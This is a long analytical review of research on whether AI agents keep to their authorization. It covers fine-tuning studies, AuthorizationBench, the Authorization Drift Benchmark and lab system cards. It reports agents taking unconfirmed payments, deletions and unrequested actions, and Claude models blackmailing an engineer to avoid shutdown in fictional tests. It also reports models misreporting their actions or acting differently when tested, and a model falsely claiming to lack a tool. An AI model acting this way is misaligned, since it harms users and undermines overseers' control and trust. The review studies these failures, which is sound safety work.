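The same training caused the fall in Qwen3-4B's irrelevance detection mentioned earlier, with wrong calls on 33 more of BFCL's 240 expert-written items. The errors were concentrated in requests that were close to what an available function could do, but didn't match it. The trained model still made no call when a request plainly needed none, such as a request for a short reminder to paste into a chat. But when a user asked for an external rate of return, it called a function that calculates the *internal* rate of return, a different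 measure of what an investment earns, and when a user asked for compound interest, it called a mortgage calculator.

The training data explain this well. All the public examples contained a call, and the few office tasks without one offered no tool that looked suitable. Training therefore never required the model to check whether a tool on the right topic could do the job, and the model lost some of its earlier ability to check this.

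Kovalenko and Redchych had filtered out the stock refusals that taught the model not to call tools, which removed examples that might have prevented this. When trained on the unfiltered data, which included about 780 conversations with such refusals, the model responded to 255 of BFCL's 400 simple Python requests by claiming to have no access to the tool it had just received. The same model solved 99% of the office tests, so those tests did not reveal the problem.

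### What each change to the training did

The researchers then tried several remedies on Qwen3-4B. The next table shows success and unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop, and irrelevance detection on BFCL's expert-written items.

| Training | Shop tasks solved (%) | Unconfirmed destructive calls | Irrelevance detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 74.4 | 7 | 88.8 |
| Office tasks and public data with stock refusals | 79.0 | 37 | 95.8 |
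| The same without the refusals | 82.6 | 24 | 75.0 |
| With declines for missing tools | 77.9 | 42 | 75.0 |
| With effect labels and renamed tools | 83.9 | 19 | 75.0 |
| With near-miss declines | 73.9 | 64 | 89.6 |
| Without the refusals, then preference training | 67.1 | 5 | 69.2 |

The version trained on stock refusals has the highest irrelevance detection only because it refused almost everything on BFCL. Yet in the shop it made 37 payments, cancellations and refunds without asking for confirmation, so reluctance to call tools in one setting doesn't ensure restraint in another.

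To teach the model to decline when a tool was missing, the researchers removed the necessary tool from a tenth of the office tasks and trained the model to say what it lacked. This didn't help on BFCL, where a plausible tool is always present. In the shop, the model made fewer calls overall but confirmed less often. The same training made Falcon3-3B almost stop using the shop's tools, from 6.2 calls per task to 0.01, which left it nearly useless there, though it broke no safety rules.

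The near-miss declines took more work to create. The researchers started from public requests that called for a tool, removed the right one and offered one to three others on a similar topic. The untrained model declined 3,831 of 6,000 such requests, and the researchers used 1,500 of those answers as training examples. Since the answers came from the untrained model, this training mostly restored judgment that the other examples had overwritten. Irrelevance detection returned to 89.6%, almost exactly its original level.

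In the shop, however, unconfirmed destructive calls rose to 64. Success fell from 86% to 5% on refunds of delivered orders and from 32% to 7% on purchases, because the model acted without asking. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that these examples made the model better at choosing between calling a tool and declining, but worse at asking for confirmation before a call. The examples teach the model to call a tool when it fits the request and to decline when it doesn't. By that rule, the model should call the shop's refund tool, because it did fit the request.

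The researchers addressed confirmation more directly by writing each tool's effect into its description, much as Model Context Protocol labels do. They also renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples, so that the model couldn't rely on a name to know when to ask. Unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance, although the share of purchases made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. Two alternative sets of names may be too few. Function masking, which uses random names, would be a stronger test.

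Preference training had the best safety result. Some of its training pairs compared asking for confirmation with acting immediately. Afterwards, the model made only 5 unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop, which was fewer than before any training, but it also solved fewer tasks than it had then. It may have learned to ask about unfamiliar tools or just attempted fewer purchases, and we can't tell which from the totals.

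### How far the small-model result goes

The researchers concluded from these tests that a model learns the cue its examples show. The habit of working efficiently carried over from the office tools to the shop, but the habit of asking for confirmation mostly did not.

The results support this conclusion for supervised fine-tuning of small models, but the design has an important gap because every trained version saw the office confirmations. A version trained on similar tasks without them might have made 50 unconfirmed calls in the shop, which would mean the confirmations did carry over to some extent. The comparison with the untrained model shows only that the confirmations didn't outweigh whatever else in the training pushed the model to act.

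None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only small adapters. The main comparisons use one training run per recipe. The simulated user follows a script, never changes its mind and approves every proposal it recognizes, even one to act on the wrong item. The replay check counts such an action as confirmed, so it misses errors that real users might catch. All the confirmation examples came from one office, which gave the models little opportunity to learn that the confirmation rule applies elsewhere.

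### Training that never mentions restraint

Other studies suggest that training a model to complete tasks can weaken its restraint even if the examples are harmless. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on ordinary web or coding tasks and then gave them harmful ones. After web training, Llama 3.1 8B completed 22.4% of ordinary web tasks, up from 2.4%. It also completed 61.9% of 63 harmful tasks, up from 23.8%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 76.2% for what appears to be the same trained model.)

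Part of this increase must come from greater skill, because an agent that is better at using websites will complete more tasks of every kind. Refusals are a better measure of restraint. On the harmful web tasks, Llama's refusal rate fell from 31.7% to 7.9% after training, but the other two models refused slightly more often. The coding results are more consistent, with refusals falling in all five models. In Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, they fell from 19.9% to 3.2%.

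The fine-tuned models kept some ability to refuse. When Hahm and colleagues started each of Llama's replies with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success rate on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. An automated search found better opening sentences, which raised refusals on web tasks by an average of 68 points and lowered success on ordinary tasks by about two points. Fine-tuning seems to have overridden these models' restraint without erasing it, so a simple repair may be possible.

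Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found a side effect in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each training set had about 1,000 examples of tool use. Dixit tested the model in a fictional company where it could leak confidential information, a choice unrelated to the harmless training examples.

| Training examples | Runs in which the model leaked (%) |
|---|---|
| None added | 4.6 |
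| ToolACE, a public dataset | 7.3 |
| Harmless tasks, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0 |
| Harmless tasks, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5 |
| Tasks with some harmful actions | 24.9 |
| The same with the harmful actions removed | 24.6 |

A developer who inspected each action would have approved the last dataset, yet it did as much damage as the unfiltered one. The results also depended on whether Claude or Gemini wrote the examples, even though both received the same tasks and instructions. Dixit thinks the model that writes the examples can pass on a tendency to the model trained on them through details such as the order of calls or the choice of tool names.

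Dixit ran the leaking test 1,000 times, but always with the same prompt, so the narrow error margins around the 15.5% figure don't show how the rate would vary in other situations. Blackmail stayed below 3% for every version, and none of them schemed in a separate test. Ordinary tool training evidently can change behavior it doesn't cover, but one scenario can't show how often this happens.

### When restraint did carry over

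Reinforcement learning has produced more encouraging results than EffectWorld's examples did. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which breaking a stated rule scores higher than any way of obeying it. In one, the agent has to complete jobs with a limited number of requests to an outside service, but going over the limit gets more work done and so raises the score.

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B either on the task reward *R* alone or on

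*R* − *λI*,

where *I* is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is 1. The penalty makes obedience the better strategy whenever *λ* is larger than the extra reward from breaking the rule. If the best obedient attempt would score 0.6 and the best disobedient one 0.9, for instance, any penalty above 0.3 is enough.

Before training, the model broke the limit on requests in 27.1% of attempts. Training on the task reward alone raised this to 75.0%, while training with the penalty lowered it to 8.3%. The model trained with the penalty still used extra requests when the instructions allowed them, so it had learned to respond to the permission rather than just to use the service less.

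Shen then tested both models on a different task, releasing work under rules that changed partway through. If an owner changed the validation rule after the work had passed, the agent needed a new report and a new approval before publishing. The model trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of attempts without breaking a rule, compared with 53.1% for the model trained only on the task reward. In a harder version, where the approval itself created new obligations, the figures were 62.5% and 27.1%.

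These results show that restraint can carry over to new kinds of work in a model as small as Qwen3-4B. One reason may be that the penalty applied to the model's own violations, whereas EffectWorld's supervised examples only showed correct behavior. Another may be that Shen's tasks varied what the user allowed while keeping the work the same, so the model had to take the permission into account to score well. But the studies also made different comparisons, since Shen's headline figures compare one trained model with another that task training had made worse, and EffectWorld has no such comparison.

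*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) tested whether a defense carries over to a wider range of tools, using attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. The researchers set up the defense with 55 file-management tasks and tested it on eight other kinds of tool, including databases and online shops. Attacks succeeded 41.0% to 63.4% of the time without a defense and at most 13.3% of the time with it. Recognizing an attack is a different skill from asking before a legitimate payment, so this is only indirect evidence about whether asking for confirmation carries over.

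A related worry is that later training will undo whatever restraint a model has learned. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested this on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models worked on simulated tasks that were legitimate but risky, such as freeing disk space without deleting anything important. Plaut trained them to prefer safer attempts, then trained them again to prefer more helpful ones. The share of the safety gain that survived was

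(*S*₁₂ − *S*₂) / (*S*₁ − *S*₂),

where *S*₁ is the safety score after safety training alone, *S*₂ the score after helpfulness training alone, and *S*₁₂ the score after both in that order. It came to 84%.

The safety gains appeared on tasks left out of training, but Plaut divided tasks rather than tools between training and testing, so some tools may have appeared in both. Across all the versions, safer models were less helpful, and training for safety and helpfulness together didn't remove the trade-off. This was surprising because the training data included attempts that scored well on both, such as those that gathered information and then offered the user clear options.

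### Reasons, and the setting in which a model learns them

Restraint failed to carry over in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which are much larger systems. Nearly all of their safety training consisted of conversations without tools. In fictional tests where they could take actions, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that this happened largely because the safety training included so little tool use.

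The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples, similar to their test situations, in which an AI had an unethical way to reach its goal and didn't take it. This lowered misbehavior on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on new examples in which the AI also explained its values and weighed its choices lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

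A model trained on 3 million tokens of data that looked nothing like the tests behaved about as well on them as one trained on 85 million tokens of situations similar to the tests, and it did better on a separate, broader audit. In the smaller dataset, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and Claude gives a careful answer based on Anthropic's written principles, with no tools involved and nothing for the AI to gain.

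The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than the subject. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles more closely. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%. Variety also helped, since adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations produced a small but significant improvement, even though the tools were useless for the requests.

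This is the strongest evidence that training can produce restraint in situations it didn't include. But the tests involved blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, which a model that thinks about ethics has an obvious reason to avoid. The PocketOS agent faced no such dilemma and apparently just made a wrong assumption about what it was deleting. Training on reasons that concern uncertainty and irreversible harm might teach a model to check such assumptions, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't test that.

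The setting of the training also affects how far a lesson spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, taught two small models four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests, under 15 different system prompts. For each of the 120 resulting models, they measured how narrowly the behavior had spread:

narrowness = (rate under the training prompt) − (average rate under other prompts).

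Before any training, they also compared the model's hidden state under each prompt with its state under the default prompt. The further a prompt moved the model from its default state, the more narrowly the behavior learned under that prompt spread (a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B). Behavior learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while behavior learned under an unusual character could stay limited to that character.

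Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They first trained a model to respond the same way under a "playful mentor" prompt as it does by default. When the model later learned to cheat under that prompt, the cheating spread almost completely to the other prompts, and narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero.

If confirmation works the same way, developers should teach it under a generic prompt rather than one for a particular shop. But a habit of acting without asking would spread just as easily. Zhao and colleagues reduced unwanted spread by penalizing changes in how the model responded under its default prompt. In reinforcement learning with a grader that the model could fool, the penalty cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% and kept the accuracy gains. A similar penalty might have let Qwen3-4B learn the office tasks without losing its caution about money. However,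 Zhao and colleagues varied system prompts but didn't test new tools.

Developers can't reliably work out such side effects in advance. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained or prompted three models, one with 120 billion parameters, to show each of 24 traits. Other traits shifted about a quarter as much as the intended one. Supervised training for cooperation, for example, made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions of the side effects of supervised fine-tuning correlated with the actual results at 0.35 at most, while results from other models correlated at 0.71. Studies of small models may therefore be a better guide to large models than intuition, though these tests used written answers instead of tool calls.

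### An experiment for large models

The missing experiment would combine EffectWorld's replay check with a much larger model and a wider range of tools. Researchers could take an open model of about 120 billion parameters and build 20 simulated workplaces, such as a clinic, a bank and a warehouse. They would use 15 for training and keep five for testing, with no tools in common. They would then train five versions on the same amount of data:

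1. Ordinary tasks that never need a confirmation.
2. The same, with confirmation examples from one workplace.
3. Confirmation examples from all 15 workplaces, with random tool names.
4. The same as version 3, with an explanation of why each action needs approval or doesn't.
5. Reinforcement learning on all 15 workplaces, with a penalty for every unconfirmed destructive call.

Version 1 would supply the comparison that EffectWorld lacks. If version 2 made fewer unconfirmed calls than version 1 in the unseen workplaces, then restraint learned from examples in even one office would have carried over. Versions 3 to 5 would show whether variety, reasons or penalties help more. The researchers should repeat each version several times, and run a 4-billion-parameter model through the same training to see whether size matters.

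The test workplaces should include pairs of tools that differ in a single fact. One tool might permanently remove a patient's record, while the other has the same name and parameters but keeps a copy for 30 days. A model that responds to tools' effects should ask before using the first and use the second freely, while one that relies on names will treat them alike.

The simulated user also needs to be less agreeable than the one in EffectWorld. It should sometimes refuse, sometimes approve an action in advance and sometimes only ask whether an action is possible. The researchers would count unconfirmed calls as a share of the times a destructive call was a real option, so that a model couldn't look safe by doing nothing. They would also count needless questions and unfinished tasks.

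Distinguishing a 4% error rate from a 1% rate takes about 420 such occasions per version. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 occasions without an error, which is feasible in a simulation.

If the best version asked before permanent deletions as reliably in the unseen workplaces as in the familiar ones, a developer could add a tool with an accurate description and expect the model to use it carefully. If the model asked reliably only in the workplaces it was trained on, every new tool that can delete, pay or send should require approval at first, however well the model behaves with the old ones.

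## Whether more capable models stay within what they were asked to do

Agents may need approval for every new tool only temporarily. If they overstep their authority because they misunderstand what they are doing, more capable models should overstep less, and developers could gradually remove the approval requirements. If capability doesn't solve the problem, consequential actions will still need approval, however good the models become.

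### Two expectations

One reason to expect more capable models to stay within what they were asked to do is that some errors look like plain mistakes. The PocketOS agent apparently guessed wrongly about what its command would affect, and a better model might have checked. The leading models in Li's study of lost requests rarely repeated a completed action because they did check. A more capable model should also be better at working out what a vague request means, and at noticing when it can't tell and has to ask.

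The pessimistic case is that skill at reaching a goal is different from respect for limits. An agent can't misuse a password it can't find, but a stronger agent finds more ways to finish a job, including some that nobody approved. It also gets further into the job, where there are more limits to overstep. Training that rewards only finished work can make this worse, as it did in Shen's experiment. And only the user knows some facts about what the agent is authorized to do, such as which of two pairs of headphones she wants to return.

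Each side could be right about a different kind of error, so the evidence has to come from tests that record both whether agents finished the task and what they did beyond their instructions.

### Forty-four real cases, turned into tests

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AuthorizationBench from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, drawn from online forums, news reports, legal documents and research. They turned each case into a contract containing the user's instruction, a set of completion criteria, and a set of actions outside the agent's authority. The agent sees only the instruction. A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion, and it oversteps if it includes at least one unauthorized action. A model judges completion and overstepping separately, so a run can complete the task and also overstep.

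In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent reports the correct fix, but it first oversteps the request by using the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

The researchers made another 242 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure on the agent, for a total of 286. The pressure might come from a vague instruction, an old instruction that no longer applies, or a proper procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut. The software lets the agent take the forbidden action, but the agent can always finish the task without it. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any forbidden action the agent proposes.

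Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, and they overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Across combinations of model, effort level and harness, the rate ranged from 10.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort) to 26.6% (GLM 5.3 at high effort), both in OpenAI's harness.

| Model | Completed the task (%) | Overstepped, low effort (%) | Overstepped, high effort (%) | Asked the user before finishing (%) |
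|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7 | 17.0 | 13.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1 | 19.7 | 19.6 | 8.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 30.0 |

Across the 24 combinations, the completion rate did not correlate with the rate of overstepping. This is limited evidence about capability, because three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, leaving little difference between them to compare. Completing a task is also poor evidence that an agent kept to its instructions, since 19.1% of the completed runs included a forbidden action. Agents sometimes overstepped without finishing the task, too. For example, when a user asked for a quarterly target figure from the workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps.

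Varying reasoning effort is a cleaner test because the same model does the same task with more or less thought. Overall, models overstepped at almost the same rate at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). But with the harnesses combined, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped significantly less with more reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 5 significantly more. Extra reasoning might help one model find reasons to hold back and the other find more useful things to do, though the experiment can't confirm this.

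Whether the forbidden action would cause harm made little difference to how often agents overstepped. In 91 pairs of tasks, the action caused direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private data, in one version and none in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 20.8% of the harmless ones, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that followed the action threshold would have held back far more often when harm was likely.

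Another 87 pairs compared planted malicious instructions with ordinary pressures. The agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% under planted instructions. Developers have trained models hard to resist planted instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the success rate in resisting one class of them rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with that model. Perhaps models improve fastest on the failures that developers train against, and developers have trained less against shortcuts that merely look convenient.

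### Agents that asked first

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task.

This is an association, so asking may not be what kept the agents within bounds. A model that happens to be cautious in a given run could both ask more questions and take fewer forbidden actions. Some tasks may also make the limits of the request more obvious, which would both prompt questions and discourage overstepping. The gap varies suspiciously, from 1.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort to almost 20 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort. *Task Success Is Not Enough* provides better evidence of a causal effect, because adding an instruction to stop and ask sharply reduced GPT-5.4's violations.

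In 68.4% of the overstepping runs in which the agent contacted the user, it asked no question until after its first forbidden action. By then, the user could only ask it to repair the damage. The simulated user always replied and never approved anything out of bounds, whereas real users are sometimes unavailable and many approve requests they haven't read.

The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in every combination of model, effort and harness. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these 720 sets of three runs. If each run had carried an independent risk of 19.2%, the figure would have been about 47%. Overstepping therefore seems to be more a fairly stable response to particular situations than a random slip, and running the agent again would often produce the same action.

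The original cases were failures that somebody thought worth reporting, and every task applies some pressure to overstep, so the 19.2% isn't an everyday rate. On the other hand, the judge looked only for the actions listed in each contract, so it missed any that the researchers hadn't foreseen. Runs were also limited to five minutes or 35 turns, much less than agents now spend on many jobs.

### A test built around temptation

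*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents the Authorization Drift Benchmark, a set of 648 tasks. Each task can be completed with permitted actions, but also offers an attractive shortcut or extra step that exceeds the agent's authority. Nobody tells the agent to take this option, which it usually finds in the result of an earlier, legitimate call.

In one case, a user asked for a scheduling poll, a link to share, and the winning time once four people had voted, which required only three tool calls. The tool results also included notes that a calendar invitation was recommended and that the summary was not saved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the request, then sent the invitations and saved the summary. The user had asked for neither, but the model listed both as completed work.

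Thirteen models, from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters, attempted the tasks up to four times each. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Completed the task (%) | Overstepped (%) | Completed it without overstepping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.5 | 60.5 | 37.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 57.1 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9 | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.3 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Ministral 14B | 82.5 | 23.6 | 62.7 |
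| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.7 | 16.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9 | 2.9 | 25.1 |

The six models that completed more than 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Ministral 14B completed fewer tasks than any of these six, but it completed more without overstepping. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and overstepping was 0.86, which appears to strongly support the pessimistic view that more capable models overstep more often.

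Cao and colleagues analyzed 644 tasks and found that 86% were completed without overstepping at least once by one of eight models, in up to 32 attempts. Of the rest, models completed 35 only by overstepping and never completed 54. But one such success doesn't show that every model could have found the permitted route, and on the average task only about a third of attempts succeeded without overstepping. A reviewer who checked 20 tasks found the permitted route fully sound in only 14.

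### Why the rates don't describe ordinary use

The researchers selected tasks that tempted models to overstep. Two models made a total of eight runs at each draft task, and a draft passed automatically only if the models overstepped in at least two runs and made all the required calls in at least one. Otherwise, another model revised the draft, for instance by strengthening the hint that led to the forbidden action. On average, the models overstepped in about one run in eight in the first round and about two in eight in later rounds. The researchers revised 568 of the final 648 tasks at least once, so the rate of overstepping partly reflects their efforts to raise it. They describe the benchmark as a stress test for this reason.

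The everyday rate also depends on how often such temptations arise, which nobody appears to have measured. If one ordinary request in 50 contained a temptation, a model that overstepped in 57% of those requests would overstep in about 1.1% of all requests. If one in 1,000 did, it would overstep in about 0.06%.

The selection also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3.6-35B, which has the highest rate of the 13 models, was one of the two used to check that the tasks were tempting. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has the second-highest, wrote and revised the tasks, so their hints may suit its own habits especially well.

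Users might welcome some of the actions the benchmark counts as overstepping. The scheduling request asks for a follow-up that suits "the team's familiarity with each other". The researchers' instructions for revising tasks call for a vague requirement like this when a task gives the agent no reason to look further. Yet the benchmark counts looking up the voters' profiles as overstepping, and 84% of the overstepping runs on this task included such a lookup. The annotators in *OverAct* objected least to extra actions when the request was vague. Sending invitations in the user's name to people outside the company is harder to defend.

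Most of the overstepping involved reading more data than the task needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 45.2% of its runs, while each of the other three types of overstepping, such as acting on people or records outside the request, appeared in 13% to 15%. Unnecessary reading can invade someone's privacy, but it rarely destroys anything, so these are not rates of deletions or payments.

### Why a weak model looks restrained

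Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 2.9% of runs, but it completed only about a quarter of the tasks. Since the temptation often appears in the result of a legitimate call, a model that gives up early never meets it. Let *e* be the share of runs in which the agent gets far enough to face a temptation, and *d* the share of those in which it gives in. The measured rate is then

overstepping rate = *e* × *d*.

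Suppose a weak agent has a chance to exceed its instructions in 20% of runs and does so in half of those, while a strong agent has a chance in 95% of runs and does so in 30% of those. The weak agent exceeds its instructions in 10% of all runs and the strong one in 28.5%, even though the strong agent is less likely to do so when it has the chance. Comparing capability and restraint requires *d*, which neither benchmark reports.

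A change of harness also made one model look safer than it was. When Qwen3.6-35B had to write a plan before carrying it out, its overstepping fell from 61% to 8%, but its completion rate also fell, from 93% to 24%. Most of the drop in overstepping probably came from the model doing less.

Comparing models that complete nearly all their tasks avoids much of this problem. Qwen3.5-397B has about 100 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-4B, but the two overstepped at almost the same rate, 43.4% and 45.0%. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6, which is between them in size, reached 54.7%. Once the researchers accounted for model family and subject area, successful runs were no more likely than failed ones to include overstepping. The strong correlation across the 13 models therefore mostly reflects differences between families, in training as well as skill. These results give little reason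 to think that making a model larger will stop overstepping or necessarily increase it.

### What the laboratories measured

Developers test each new model themselves, and some results have improved while others have worsened. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a low overall rate of misbehavior, comparable to that of Opus 4.5, but an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings". According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the company's risk report on the same model included instances of the model sending emails without permission.

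*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a rate of 0.8% on a test of destructive actions in production systems, down from 25.0% for Opus 4.5. On a separate test in Claude Code, the rate fell from 40–48% for Opus 4.6 to 18–25%. The problem looks nearly solved on the first test but only about half solved on the second, so a developer who had run only one of them would have misjudged the result of the other.

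Mythos 5 then did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's alignment tests, and still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". This matters for the optimistic case because better understanding should help an agent that deletes the wrong database after misreading the situation, but not one that acts even though its internal state already marks the action as out of bounds.

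OpenAI's best result is for GPT-6 Astra, which it found drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra was also better at staying within its authorized scope. One of the new tests, according to Fast Company Middle East, gives the model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it was meant to do. OpenAI cautions that Astra may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and that its written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information. If the flags depend partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could be because misbehavior was harder to detect.

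The trend reversed weeks later. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor at reporting its actions honestly and asking permission before acting. It sometimes went ahead and used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The two faults make each other worse, since a user can't undo an unauthorized action that the agent hasn't disclosed.

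| Newer model | Compared with | What the developer tested | Result for the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Overly agentic computer use | Worse |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 | Destructive actions in production | Better (25.0% to 0.8%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Reckless actions in Claude Code | Better (40–48% to 18–25%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Alignment tests overall | Slightly worse |
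| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Avoiding overwrites of users' work | Slightly worse (0.88 to 0.83) |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Serious flags on coding tasks | Better (about half) |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Asking before going further | Worse |

Rates of overstepping fall between some generations, sometimes by a lot, but not reliably. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest counterexample to the idea that capability is enough, because the same company released it within weeks of its predecessor and it was more capable but less restrained. GPT-6 Astra did improve, but its developer had also deliberately changed its training. More capable models may learn more from such training, which would make the optimists partly right, but developers still have to provide it.

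The public record probably overstates how much models have improved at staying within what they were asked to do. When a company shelves a model that oversteps too much, users see only the versions that passed, so released models improve faster than trained models as a whole. This is good for users, but the improvement depends on someone testing models before release.

A lower rate of unauthorized actions doesn't guarantee less harm. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment risk, because it could do more damage, used methods that people find harder to follow, and gave them reason to watch it less closely. If a new model oversteps half as often per task but its users give it four times as many tasks, the number of unauthorized actions doubles. Counts alone can also mislead. Axios'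 *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in cybersecurity tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of attempts, these counts don't give a rate for either model.

### Running the same tasks on every generation

The comparisons in the table use different tests, and the tests change over time. OpenAI warns that scores in earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones because it revises its graders and datasets. It updated some of the alignment tests less than three weeks after publishing the Astra card, though it reran Astra on the new versions.

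A fixed set of tasks would separate changes in the models from changes in the tests. An outside body could run every new model on the same tasks, with the same harness and judge, and rerun the older models whenever it had to replace any of these. It should keep half of the tasks secret. If models overstepped less often on the public half but not on the secret half, developers would have trained them to pass the test. Some tasks should be replays of real work, like OpenAI's coding tasks or the real overeager actions Anthropic used to test auto mode, since a model is less likely to recognize these as a test.

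The results should give the rate of overstepping among runs in which the agent had the opportunity, so that a weak older model doesn't look careful. They should list unneeded reading separately from deletions, payments and messages. It would also help to test each generation of a model before and after safety training. If only the safety-trained versions improved from one generation to the next, the training would be responsible. If both versions improved, capability itself would be helping.

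Detecting a halving in the rate of overstepping would take more tasks as models got better. AuthorizationBench is already large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 19.2% to 9.6%, which takes about 200 runs per model. For a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, the same chance takes about 23,500 runs per model. Most of those runs would need to be on different tasks, because agents tend to overstep repeatedly on the same ones.

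Even with steady progress, approval gates could remain necessary for a while. If the 19.2% halved with every generation, it would take eight generations to fall below 0.1%. The everyday rate starts lower, but a few mistakes in 10,000 are too many for an action like the PocketOS deletion. Developers could remove approval from minor, reversible actions much earlier, once the rate for those actions fell below their thresholds.
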